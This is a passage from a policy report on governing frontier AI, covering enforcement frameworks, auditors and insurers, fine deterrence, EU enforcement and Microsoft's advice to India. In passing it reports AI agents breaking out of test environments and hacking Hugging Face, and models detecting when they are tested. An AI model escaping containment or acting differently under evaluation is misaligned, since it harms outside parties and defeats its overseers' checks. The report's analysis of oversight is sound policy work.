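| Industry consortium | Developers that join | Auditors that the consortium accredits | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
| Strengthened self-regulation | Nobody | The developer, with optional government help | None | Low |

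Under the government-enforced framework, an agency would sort developers into tiers by training computation, with the strictest duties above 10^26 operations. Developers would report significant security incidents within 72 hours. In the top tier, government hackers would also try to break into developers' systems. A developer that failed an inspection might get 30 days to fix a critical problem and 90 days for a moderate one. The lowest tier is the framework's weak spot because it has no minimum size. Taken literally, the rules would make a student register a tiny model, so a country that copied them would need to add an exemption.

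The consortium would have committees to write standards, accredit auditors, award certificates and settle disputes. Members would probably take its rules more seriously because they helped to write them, and the rules would be more practical. But developers could leave if complying became too expensive, which would give the consortium a reason to keep the rules lenient. The payment-card industry can enforce its rules more easily, because a shop that can't take cards loses sales immediately. An AI developer that lost its certificate would lose very little unless its customers insisted on one.

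Strengthened self-regulation adds government help to what companies already do. Intelligence agencies could warn developers about foreign hackers, and government teams could test developers' defences or help vet their staff. Careful developers would benefit a good deal, but the help is optional, so careless ones could decline all of it.

Mitch and colleagues recommend that governments choose between government-led and industry-led frameworks based on how dangerous they think frontier AI could become, with government enforcement for catastrophic risks. This is sensible but incomplete, because a government also has to consider whether it could staff the agency. In the medical privacy example, a strong law achieved little with only 60 investigators to enforce it.

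### Who can do the checking

Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute have the most independent funding, since taxpayers pay them and no developer can cut their budget. But they need the developer's consent to test and can't stop a release. They also lose staff to the companies they test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has worked with the British government, says in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that several officials he was working with suddenly resigned and took good jobs at OpenAI. This is one person's experience, but such departures deprive the institute of expertise, and a tester who hopes for such a job may hesitate to write a damning report.

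Senator Kelly proposes resident examiners who would work inside AI companies, as inspectors already do at American nuclear plants. They could see unreleased models and talk informally with engineers. An examiner at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the agents' notes two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But people who work alongside a company's staff for years tend to adopt the staff's view of what is reasonable, so the agency should move examiners between companies every few years.

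Paid auditors let a government check more companies than its own staff could. But the developer usually chooses the auditor, as it would under the White House accord and RAND's model for federal use. Accreditation keeps out incompetent auditors but doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient competent one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors from a list and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

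Insurers also check firms, because they pay when something goes wrong. Trout says they can charge careless firms more, insist on precautions, refuse cover, or refuse to pay a firm that broke the policy's terms. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and have sometimes encouraged clients to meet requirements only formally or to hide information. Trout would therefore prefer a single specialised insurer for the major AI developers, ideally one they own together, so that each would have a financial interest in the others' safety.

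| Checker | Who pays | Access | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers, as in Britain | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share | The developer can refuse a test; the testers can't stop a release |
| Resident examiners | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Staff, offices and unreleased models, if the law guarantees it | The regulator, if the law lets it stop a release |
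| Paid auditor | The developer | What the contract or the law allows | The developer can dismiss the auditor, unless a regulator appoints it |
| Insurer | The developer, through premiums | What the insurer demands before it offers cover | The insurer can refuse cover, which stops a release only if cover is compulsory |
| Licensed private overseer | Presumably the developer, through fees | A yearly audit, plus any monitoring the overseer requires | The overseer can withdraw a certificate but can't stop a release |

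These checkers can work together, and Axios reports that the EU favours several independent checks over relying on a company's own. If two testers each miss a certain danger 30% of the time and work independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time. The gain is much smaller if they run the same tests, because they tend to miss the same things.

### Private overseers with a government licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the licensed overseer in the last row. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that overseers who compete for clients would find better and cheaper ways to check AI. The idea draws on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal would cover.

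The system would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private overseers with technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part picks an overseer and agrees to meet its safety and security standards.
3. The overseer audits the developer once a year.
4. While the developer holds a certificate, people whom its customers harm by misusing its models can't sue it for damages.
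5. The commission regularly reviews the overseers and can cancel a licence, for example if an overseer ignores violations.

If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The protection doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example, from April 2025, is a model that escapes from a secure environment and harms outsiders. Something similar happened to Hugging Face fifteen months later, and it would have kept its right to sue.

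Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company over a caller's fraud, and AI has so many uses that its developers could otherwise be liable for almost anything people do with it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone company doesn't screen calls for fraud, while an AI developer can filter out requests for help with a pathogen. The threat of a lawsuit is one reason to build a good filter. As compromises, Ball suggests that the protection could stop above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or that courts could presume a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise.

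When overseers compete, developers may all choose the laxest one. Ball's main safeguard is that cancelling an overseer's licence removes the protection from every developer it certified. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lenient overseer, and B's model then causes a disaster. If the commission cancels the overseer's licence, A loses its protection too, even if it did nothing wrong. A therefore has a reason to avoid an overseer with a reputation for leniency.

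Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission may be unwilling to use it. If one overseer certified five of the six largest developers, cancelling its licence would expose all five to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The developers would lobby hard against it, and a commission that had never cancelled a licence might back down. A limit on each overseer's market share would make the threat more believable, as would smaller penalties, such as fining the overseer or barring it from taking new clients.

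Developers could also switch overseers after a bad audit. The commission could require a new overseer to read the previous one's reports. But the scheme is voluntary, so the developer with the most to hide could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a firm with a turnover of $50 billion can save $100 million by skipping a safety test. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost it $1.5 billion. If the firm cares only about money, it does better by running the test when the chance of having to pay that fine is higher than about 6.7% ($100 million divided by $1.5 billion).

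| Fine | Cost to this firm | Chance of a fine above which the test pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 6.7% |
| 2% of turnover | $1 billion | 10% |
| 0.3% of turnover | $150 million | 66.7% |
| $1 million | $1 million | None |

A $1 million fine can't deter the firm even if the regulator is certain to catch it, because the firm still comes out $99 million ahead. California's $1 million maximum applies to each violation, so the state would have to prove more than 100 violations before the fines exceeded the saving. The 0.3% row matters because regulators seldom impose the maximum. A fine of a tenth of the EU's limit, or $150 million, deters the firm only if the regulator catches it at least two times out of three.

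Fines that grow each day are another option. In the RAND team's example for critical violations, the fine starts at $10 million and rises by $5 million a day until the firm fixes the problem. After 18 days, the fine has cancelled out the firm's $100 million saving. The team suggests capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2%, so that fines don't ruin small developers.

The chance of a fine can fall below 6.7% because the regulator has to notice the missing test, prove a violation and then impose the full fine. Suppose it has a 30% chance of noticing, a 50% chance of proving a violation if it notices, and a 40% chance of imposing the full fine if it proves one. The overall chance is only 6%, so the firm skips the test. Skipping may also save the firm much more than the cost of the test. If testing delays a launch by a month and the model would earn $500 million in that month, skipping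 the test is worth $600 million, and the chance of a fine has to exceed 40% to deter the firm.

Skipping the test is also less attractive because customers may leave and victims may sue. If the regulator could also take the model off the market, costing the firm $2 billion in sales on top of the fine, a 2.9% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

This calculation also assumes that a firm's leaders judge the odds correctly and care about the whole firm. Trout points out that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident and that managers may care more about this year's profits. A founder who thinks there is a 2% chance of a fine will skip the test even if the real chance is 10%. A firm that expects a government rescue after a disaster has even less to fear, and one close to bankruptcy may not be able to pay the fine at all.

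A regulator can often raise the chance of detection more easily than a legislature can raise the fine. If developers must file their test results before a release, a missing result is obvious, and inspectors can spend their time checking whether the results are genuine. For the most severe dangers, the law should also let the regulator delay the release until the results arrive.

### The EU's first cases

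Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for evaluation, order providers to reduce a risk, and fine them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. These powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission needs that last power because a company with something to hide could otherwise do better by staying silent.

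The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The first cases arose before the enforcement powers took effect. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with the two companies about break-ins by their models. An association of small European technology firms complained that Europe had responded with silence. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

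Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by late August the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

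*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and used its legal powers to ask for more. If that is right, it is a good example of how regulators can use compulsory powers when voluntary cooperation falls short.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although press accounts in October called this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations.

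The AI Act's research exemption makes these cases legally difficult. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding the exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore presents the inquiries as a first test of the Act. The Commission could lose the argument even if both companies were careless. A country writing its own law can avoid the dispute by stating that the research exemption ends when a model reaches a system outside the developer's control.

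Staffing may matter as much as the law. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The office was due to gain another 38 people in the summer, but even if all of them worked on safety, the total would be 78, below the 100 that the drafters of the EU's code wanted for the safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A safety staff of 78 could pursue two large cases but would struggle to read 30 companies' replies closely at the same time.

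### Protecting the checkers from capture

A regulator with the powers and staff it needs can still be captured. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter whose signatories include Transparency International and Oxfam, sets out ten safeguards for private bodies that write standards. The signatories wrote it with climate standards in mind, but most of it applies equally well to AI.

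One safeguard is to publish who funds the body, how much each funder gives, rather than just the total, and on what conditions. Readers of an auditor's reports ought to know, for example, if three developers each provide 30% of its income, because any one of them could threaten its survival by leaving.

Boards need a balance of interests, which is easy to fake. A standards board might have 12 seats, with four each for developers, independent experts and civil society. If two of the experts also earn consulting fees from developers, people with a financial tie to the industry hold half the votes. The letter therefore calls for precise definitions of each group, a public register of members' interests, and a ban on companies choosing the representatives of other groups. Small organisations may also need money and time to take part, or their seats will often be empty.

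Limits on moving between oversight bodies and industry are harder to design. The letter calls for a cooling-off period before people who leave a standards body can work for the industry it covers. Ball would make overseers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep people who recently worked for developers off overseers' boards, and limit the proportion of staff with an industry background. He doesn't want to ban people with that background altogether, because many of those who understand frontier models learned by building them.

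A long cooling-off period could also put good candidates off public work. A specialist who would take a pay cut to test models for the government may still refuse the job if she can't work in her field for two years afterwards. A narrower rule would bar her for a year from working for any developer whose models she tested, and pay her for that year. Paying each departing specialist this way is expensive, but a testing institute has few enough specialists to afford it.

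The letter recommends restrictions on auditors selling other services to the companies they assess. An auditor with a $2 million audit contract and a $20 million consulting contract from the same developer would be reluctant to fail it. The signatories also want auditors to hear from workers and affected communities, not just from managers. At OpenAI, that would have included the employees who reportedly warned about security months before the breach.

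## Reading what companies recommend to developing countries

A company that sells AI to a government has a conflict of interest when it advises that government on AI rules. The advice may still be good, because the company knows things that officials don't. Large companies often publish nearly the same paper in several countries, so officials can learn a lot by comparing the versions.

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India* is a good paper to practise on. The company released a global version on 25 May 2023 and a shorter European one in June. Its president, Brad Smith, posted the Indian foreword as *India's AI Opportunity* on 23 August (Smith, 2023), just over two weeks before India hosted the G20 leaders' summit.

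### Five proposals for India

Microsoft recommended that India:

1. build on government-led AI safety frameworks
2. require "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure
3. give different legal duties to those who run AI applications, models and data centres
4. promote transparency, for example with a public register of high-risk systems, and give academics and non-profits access to AI
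5. form partnerships between government and companies to deal with the social problems AI brings.

These proposals fill about 20 of the paper's 50 pages. Most of the rest describes Microsoft's internal rules and seven Indian projects, all involving Microsoft. The projects sound worthwhile, but the paper describes no failures. It also attributes yield increases of 10–30% to an app that advises farmers when to sow, without giving the yields of similar farmers who didn't use it.

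Microsoft's main argument for building on existing frameworks is speed. It adds that India was already aligning its draft AI standards with international ones, which would help Indian companies get their evidence of compliance accepted abroad. Both points are fair, but they also suit Microsoft. The company helped to develop NIST's framework and had already promised to follow it, so this proposal would require little of it, while the proposals on safety brakes and licences would require much more.

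### How a safety brake would work

Smith's favourite comparison is with the lift brake that the inventor Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854. Otis had his lift's cable cut in front of a crowd, and the brake stopped the fall. Microsoft wants a similar brake for AI that runs power grids, water systems, emergency services or city traffic, and proposes four steps.

An invented city shows what they involve. Its water utility uses an AI system to set pump speeds and open valves.

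1. The government defines which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggests those that affect large networks, direct physical equipment, act at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm. The pump controller meets all four conditions. A chatbot that answers questions about water bills doesn't.
2. The developer builds the brake into the system. The controller has to notice when it is doing something unintended and disengage, for example if pressure falls outside a set range.
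3. The utility tests the controller with its own pumps and monitors it afterwards. A model that behaved well elsewhere could still fail on an old network with leaking pipes.
4. The controller runs only in a licensed data centre, whose operator can step in if the utility's own brake fails.

The lift is an imperfect comparison because a water system, unlike a lift, isn't safe when it stops. Once the brake has stopped the AI, the utility needs engineers who can run the pumps by hand, and it may lose them if the AI does the job well for five years. None of the four steps requires the utility to keep those engineers or rehearse the handover.

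The last step also gives the data centre's operator a lot of power over a public service. Microsoft wants the operator to be able to intervene but doesn't say when it may do so or who can order it to. If the data centre belongs to a foreign company, a court or ministry in another country might give that order. A government that adopts the idea should decide in advance who can use the second brake and how the utility can challenge a mistake.

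Microsoft acknowledged that a very capable AI might get around its brakes. It responded that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time, and found them unable to evade human oversight. That was reasonable evidence in 2023, and Microsoft called for more research, but it is no longer reassuring because OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in 2026. Officials reading the paper now should still use the proposal, but they should not rely on that response to the objection.

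### Duties and licences for each layer

Microsoft divides the technology behind a chatbot into layers and wants the law to set separate duties for each layer. The welfare ministry's chatbot from the earlier example would then involve three sets of duties.

| Layer | In the example | Main duties | Who has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The ministry's chatbot | Obey existing laws, and any new ones on its use | The ministry |
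| Highly capable model | The model the ministry rents | Announce large training runs, assess risks, test with outside experts, get a licence, monitor the model after release | The developer |
| Data centre | The computers that run the model | Get a licence based on security, safety and possibly compliance with export controls | The data centre's operator |

A new regulator would issue the licences. Microsoft would start with a compute threshold to decide which models need a licence, then replace it with a test of what models can do. It had already acknowledged in 2023 that better training methods would make a compute threshold unreliable.

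Banks must follow "know your customer" rules, which require them to check who their clients are and watch for suspicious payments. Microsoft proposes adapting these rules to AI by adding duties to know the cloud and the content. Developers would have to use only licensed data centres, cloud companies would have to know which customers are using a model for sensitive purposes, and AI-generated video and audio would have to be labelled so the public can recognise it. Microsoft also suggests that data centres report any use of computing large enough to be a major training run, which would help a regulator find a developer that hadn't applied for a licence.

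The scheme gives each duty to someone who can carry it out, since the ministry can't test a model before its release and the developer doesn't know the ministry's benefit rules. But the duties concerning models fit a country without frontier developers less well. The paper doesn't settle whether OpenAI would have to tell an Indian regulator before training a model in the United States. A licence to offer the finished model to customers in India would be easier to enforce, because the regulator could act against sales in its own market.

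### What changed from one version to the next

Microsoft wrote its global paper largely for US policymakers. The European chapter, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023), came out while the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

| Proposal | Global version, May 2023 | European version, June 2023 | Indian version, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | A US executive order makes suppliers of critical AI declare that they follow NIST's framework | The AI Act is the framework; public buyers could demand third-party audits | Governments "could explore" adding requirements to purchasing rules, with no method of checking |
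| Safety brakes | Four steps; names the US officials who identify critical infrastructure | A summary of the same idea | The same four steps; names no Indian agency |
| Layers | Licences for powerful models and data centres | New regulation of powerful models, but licences for them only in a voluntary international code | Licences for powerful models and data centres |
| Transparency and access | Public register; US research computing opened to allies such as Japan, the UK and the EU | Supports the Act's database and its rules on labelling | Public register; US research computing opened to universities "internationally" |
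| Partnerships | Work against terrorist videos and Russian cyberattacks | General statements about democracy, skills and the environment | AI guidelines from NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's association |

Microsoft's Indian version keeps the licensing plan almost intact, so not all the rules it offered a developing country were weak. The purchasing advice is the weakest part. It omits both the formal declaration that American suppliers would have had to make and the outside audit that European ones might have faced. An Indian official could have asked Microsoft to accept the European wording.

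Some of the localisation is careful. The global version used the US drug and aviation regulators as examples of agencies that need AI experts, and the Indian version uses India's. It also discusses the planned Digital India Act and India's new data protection law, mentions India's G20 presidency, and suggests that many countries will look to India for leadership on AI rules.

Other passages show that somebody adapted the text in a hurry. The Indian version refers to data centres in Iowa "described above", although the earlier passage no longer mentions Iowa. It praises research at universities "across the country", meaning the United States. These slips help a reader spot passages that nobody reconsidered for India, though they don't make any proposal wrong.

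The phrase "export control compliance" is a more serious example. In the global version, a data centre might have to help enforce US export controls to keep its licence. The Indian version keeps the phrase but doesn't specify whose controls it means. If it means US controls, an Indian regulator could punish an Indian data centre for breaking a foreign government's rules. This risk became easier to see in June 2026, when the United States used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models.

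### When existing law is enough

The global and Indian versions both argue that many uses of AI need no new law, because a company can't avoid existing laws by blaming its AI. The global paper gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. US law already forbids the bank to discriminate by race or gender, so the bank must make sure its AI doesn't.

The Indian version keeps the argument but leaves out the bank example, which would have been awkward because India had no general law against discrimination by private companies. If a lender's AI had turned down an applicant because of her caste or religion, she might have struggled to find a law that helped her. Existing law is enough only where it covers the harm, someone can prove a breach, and a court will hear the case in time to matter.

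Microsoft also published its advice when the Indian government was making conflicting statements about regulating AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the government told Parliament in April 2023 that it wasn't considering a law on AI, while around the same time the technology ministry's plan for the Digital India Act referred to regulating high-risk AI systems. Microsoft's advice partly matched both positions, since it recommended existing law for most applications and licences for the most powerful models. Microsoft may have sincerely held this view, because the global version of its paper made the same division before the company adapted it for India.

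### Telling changes from motives

Comparing versions shows what a company changed but seldom why. For example, the global paper describes how technology companies helped Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks and mentions $450 million in assistance from Microsoft, but the Indian paper leaves all this out. Because India has long had close relations with Russia, a reader might conclude that Microsoft was avoiding offence, though the omission alone does not establish that motive.

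But the European chapter doesn't mention Ukraine either, even though few audiences would have been more sympathetic. Microsoft may just have cut a long passage from both. The theory about India could still be true, but the missing passage is poor evidence for it.

The European treatment of licences is harder to explain by length alone. The chapter supports "new regulations" for powerful models but moves licences for them into a voluntary code for the G7 group of rich democracies. Perhaps Microsoft didn't want to add a demanding requirement to a nearly finished law. Its later British version offers some support for this. That version reuses much of the European text but restores the diagram with licences for models, and Britain was not negotiating a comparable law. However, an editor's choice of diagram could also explain the difference.

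Readers usually don't need to know why a company's recommendations differ between countries. If the European text includes an audit recommendation and the Indian one doesn't, India can ask for the audit whatever the reason.

### Whether licences favour large cloud companies

People often suspect that such proposals would protect the company making them. Microsoft rents out data centres, so a rule that requires powerful models and infrastructure controllers to run in licensed data centres could bring it customers. The paper addresses this concern by stating that a licensed operator need not be a "hyperscale" provider, meaning one of the few companies with enormous networks of data centres. A power company could build its own facility and apply for a licence, and developers would have several suppliers to choose from.

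The cost of the licence matters as much as the legal question. Suppose every licensed operator must spend $4 million a year on guards, security engineers and audits, plus $10 for each AI chip. Renting a comparable chip costs $15,000 a year.

| Operator | AI chips | Yearly cost of the licence | Cost per chip | Share of the chip's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | 100,000 | $5 million | $50 | 0.3% |
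| Shared public data centre | 20,000 | $4.2 million | $210 | 1.4% |
| Power company | 500 | $4.005 million | $8,010 | 53% |

The power company may apply on the same legal terms as the large cloud company, but it would be foolish to, so it would rent from the cloud company instead. If the fixed cost were $100,000 instead of $4 million, the power company would pay $210 per chip, and running its own facility could make sense. The suspicion is therefore justified if fixed costs are high, but much less so if they are low.

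In this example, a shared public data centre is better than lowering the requirements for small operators, because a power grid needs protection from hackers no matter who owns the computers. Sharing keeps the strict standard and brings the cost down to 1.4% of the rent. Microsoft's paper supports shared public computing for researchers but doesn't discuss it for infrastructure operators.

Licensing wouldn't help Microsoft against Google or Amazon, which could afford a licence just as easily, and Microsoft would have to follow the rules too. Smaller local cloud companies and developers that publish their models' weights are more likely to lose out. A model that may run only in licensed data centres can't also be free for anyone to download. Meta had released Llama 2 for download a month before the Indian paper appeared, and models like it are often the cheapest way for a university or start-up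 in a poorer country to run AI on its own computers. A high threshold would have exempted most such models in 2023. The licence requirement would matter more as published models became more capable, and the danger it is meant to control would also grow.

Microsoft wants common standards, so that a system "certified as safe" in one country qualifies as safe in another. This would save a large exporter from repeating its tests in 50 countries, and it would also help an Indian start-up that wants to sell in Europe. But a country could give up tests it needs. A foreign certificate might show that a model resists requests for help with a cyberattack, which is much the same danger in Delhi and Brussels. It is unlikely to show whether the welfare chatbot gives correct answers in a minority language. A country can accept the foreign result on cyberattacks and still test the chatbot itself.

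### Speaking to the Global South

Microsoft hoped India would help build support for responsible AI in the Global South, the common term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. It had started a fellowship with the Stimson Center, a US think tank, to hear from people in these regions. The fellows came from 13 countries, including Nigeria, Peru, Indonesia and India. But the paper was published before this consultation had finished, and the fellows' conclusions were due later that year.

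Microsoft reused the text widely. The Japanese version presents the company's ideas "placed in the Japanese context", and the Indian version uses the same phrase with the country changed. The website of the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments across the region, republished the global foreword as *How Do We Best Govern AI?* (Smith), with a note that it did so in collaboration with Microsoft. In the Philippines, a newspaper ran *Guardrails for the future* (Jose), an article by a Microsoft technology officer that repeats parts of the foreword. An official who read the same proposals in three places might have thought three organisations had reached them independently.

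Early coverage in India mostly relayed the proposals. Telangana Today's *Brad Smith of Microsoft presents five-point blueprint for harnessing India’s AI potential* (2023), a news agency story, led with India's chance to shape the global discussion. The Northlines highlighted the licensing plan and Microsoft's offer to help the government decide which models would need a licence. That offer deserved more scrutiny because Microsoft's own products would be among those affected.

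Digital Watch's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith shares blueprint for India’s AI governance* gave readers more to judge the advice by, noting that Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI, whose models would need licences under the plan. By December, a report on AI governance in India from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, was citing the blueprint close to the government's own strategy and datasets programme. ORF (2023) named Microsoft as the source, but citing a company paper alongside government initiatives gives it more standing.

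### From licences to cloud and skills

Microsoft's later papers put more weight on adoption. *AI in Africa*, from around the start of 2024, calls "cloud-first policies" crucial for African countries in its foreword. Under such policies, public bodies rent computing over the internet unless they have a good reason not to. Microsoft sells that service and had already built data centres in Cape Town and Johannesburg. The foreword supports "thoughtful" regulation of privacy, ethics and bias, but doesn't mention licences.

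Governance also moved from the first chapter in the Indian paper to the third in the African one, after an explanation of AI and a chapter on spreading access to it. Microsoft kept some safety material in the African paper, whose governance chapter cites NIST's framework and the tests of whether GPT-4 and Claude could evade oversight. But the paper's foreword has much more about cloud computing than about dangerous models.

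The foreword also says that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy if African businesses captured 10% of the global AI market, a figure officials should check before repeating. It implies a market of $15 trillion. The foreword also describes $1.5 trillion as half of Africa's yearly output, which puts that output at $3 trillion, or roughly 3% of the world's. Africa would therefore need a share of the AI market more than three times its share of the world economy, in an industry where it starts well behind. This makes the figure close to useless as a forecast, even though the arithmetic is correct.

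Richer countries got the same mixture of promises and proposals. The British paper promises £2.5 billion for data centres, more than 20,000 advanced chips and AI training for a million people, then presents the five proposals. In Indonesia, Microsoft's *Indonesia’s AI Moment for Southeast Asia* announced in January 2024, under a headline about innovation and the digital economy, that the company would voluntarily follow a government circular on AI ethics. The circular wasn't binding, so Microsoft could support it at very little risk.

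Other companies made similar offers. Google's *AI Sprinters*, a 2024 paper for emerging economies, recommended cloud computing, training and better public data. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering governments help with local data centres, versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens and funds for start-ups. The programme included work on security and safety, but as part of a commercial partnership and without a new regulator. Anthropic signed an agreement with Rwanda in February 2026 to use its models in areas such as health and education. Meta promoted Llama as a model local firms could download and adapt, which made them less dependent on cloud companies but left them to handle most of the safety work.

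The promises at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that same month fit the pattern. Frontier developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and cultures. Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion by 2030 on bringing AI to the Global South. At Seoul in 2024, by contrast, companies had promised to hold back a model if they couldn't make its risks acceptable. The language tests would help the welfare ministry more than the Seoul promise did, because they address its chatbot's main weakness, but they would do nothing to stop the release of a dangerous model.

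The emphasis therefore moved from licences for powerful models to access, training and buildings. Company strategy only partly explains this. Many governments wanted investment more than rules, which is reasonable for a country without reliable electricity or trained engineers. The companies also became less keen on licences at home. Sam Altman asked the US Congress for a licensing system in May 2023, but OpenAI's federal plan of June 2026 would let a developer release a model even if the government's evaluators objected. The absence of licences from a recent paper doesn't mean the danger has passed, because models have become far more capable since 2023.

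### Questions to put to a company's paper

- Which other countries received a version, and what did theirs include that ours doesn't?
- What would each proposal make the company do that it doesn't already do?
- Who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that failed?
- Where the paper relies on existing law, which law is it, and has anyone won a case under it?
- What would a licence or certificate cost the smallest local firm that needs one?
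- Do any phrases, such as "export control compliance", bring in another government's rules?
- Who could switch the system off, and who would run the service afterwards?
- Which claims about what AI can't do have gone out of date?
- Does any evidence for the benefits come from someone who doesn't sell the product?
- If the company also offers data centres or training, would the offer stand if the government rejected its advice on regulation?

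## Fitting the framework to a country with few regulators and no frontier developer

A government that rejects a company's advice still needs staff to run whatever it adopts instead. Most countries use models that companies trained abroad. Their officials can't inspect the training and may have only a handful of colleagues who can test the finished models. Those tests have also become less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues found.

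In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10% of people use AI, so governments there have some time to prepare but few local failures to learn from.

### Powers over models trained abroad

Public purchasing is usually the quickest tool, because a ministry can put conditions in a contract without waiting for parliament. It could ask a chatbot supplier for error rates in each official language, for example, and for logs that officials can read. The conditions should also cover free trials. A rule that covers only purchases would not apply to a company that gives schools a year of free access, and teachers may depend on the product by the time the company starts charging.

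A small buyer has little bargaining power by itself. Suppose a developer would have to spend $500,000 to test a model properly in Swahili and fix the problems it finds, and one ministry's contract would earn it $150,000. The developer would refuse a contract that required this work. If four governments with Swahili-speaking citizens put the same requirement in their contracts, they would offer $600,000 in total, which would cover the work.

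A government can't use its purchasing rules to control how private companies use AI, but it can use its sector regulators. A central bank has no authority over how OpenAI trains a model, but it licenses the banks that use one, so it can require them to test the model on local applicants before letting it decide on loans.

Data protection law can affect training. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' public posts. The authority let Meta resume about two months later, after the company agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. Consumer law can reach foreign companies too. Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over WhatsApp's handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria,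 but it didn't withdraw them.

A government can also block a product. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's Grok in January 2026, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children without consent. Both countries restored access within about a month, after receiving promises of better safeguards. Regulators in larger markets were pressing xAI at the same time, so the two blocks may not have been decisive. Blocking also works poorly against a model that many local businesses need.

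None of these powers would let a government find out before release whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. A country without specialist testers has to rely on other countries' tests or the developer's own to learn that.

### India's guidelines of November 2025

India has no frontier developer, but it is paying for models of its own and has far more engineers and bargaining power than most countries in this position. News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reported that the country's IT ministry released a national framework on 5 November 2025. A committee appointed by the ministry wrote the framework. The committee was chaired by a professor, consisted mostly of officials, and had more than 2,500 public comments on an earlier draft to work from. The framework is therefore government-led, although it relies heavily on voluntary action.

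Ravindran, Singh and colleagues (2025) begin *India AI Governance Guidelines* with seven principles adapted from a report for the central bank. One of these, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other considerations are equal. They conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law "at this stage" and that existing regulators should govern AI use in each sector. They also tell regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless necessary, so Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan for India had little influence on the guidelines.

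The committee did look for gaps in existing law, and a foreign drafter would probably miss its best example. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some families use them to abort girls. An AI model that reads medical scans could also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review the ban with such models in mind. It also found that the Information Technology Act of 2000 defines an "intermediary", a company that handles other people's content, broadly enough to include cyber cafes. The Act protects intermediaries from some lawsuits, but the committee doubted that many systems that generate content would qualify.

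The committee suggested that companies voluntarily publish reports on their systems' risks and that the government reward careful companies, for example with public recognition or access to supervised trials. Regulators could later make some measures compulsory. The government's own summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), concedes that the voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that users often have no effective way to complain.

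The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report failures in confidence and without fear of penalties, and regulators would keep compatible local databases that feed the national one. This suits a country with few inspectors, because they could use the reports to decide where to look. But a company may still choose to hide a serious failure, even with these protections.

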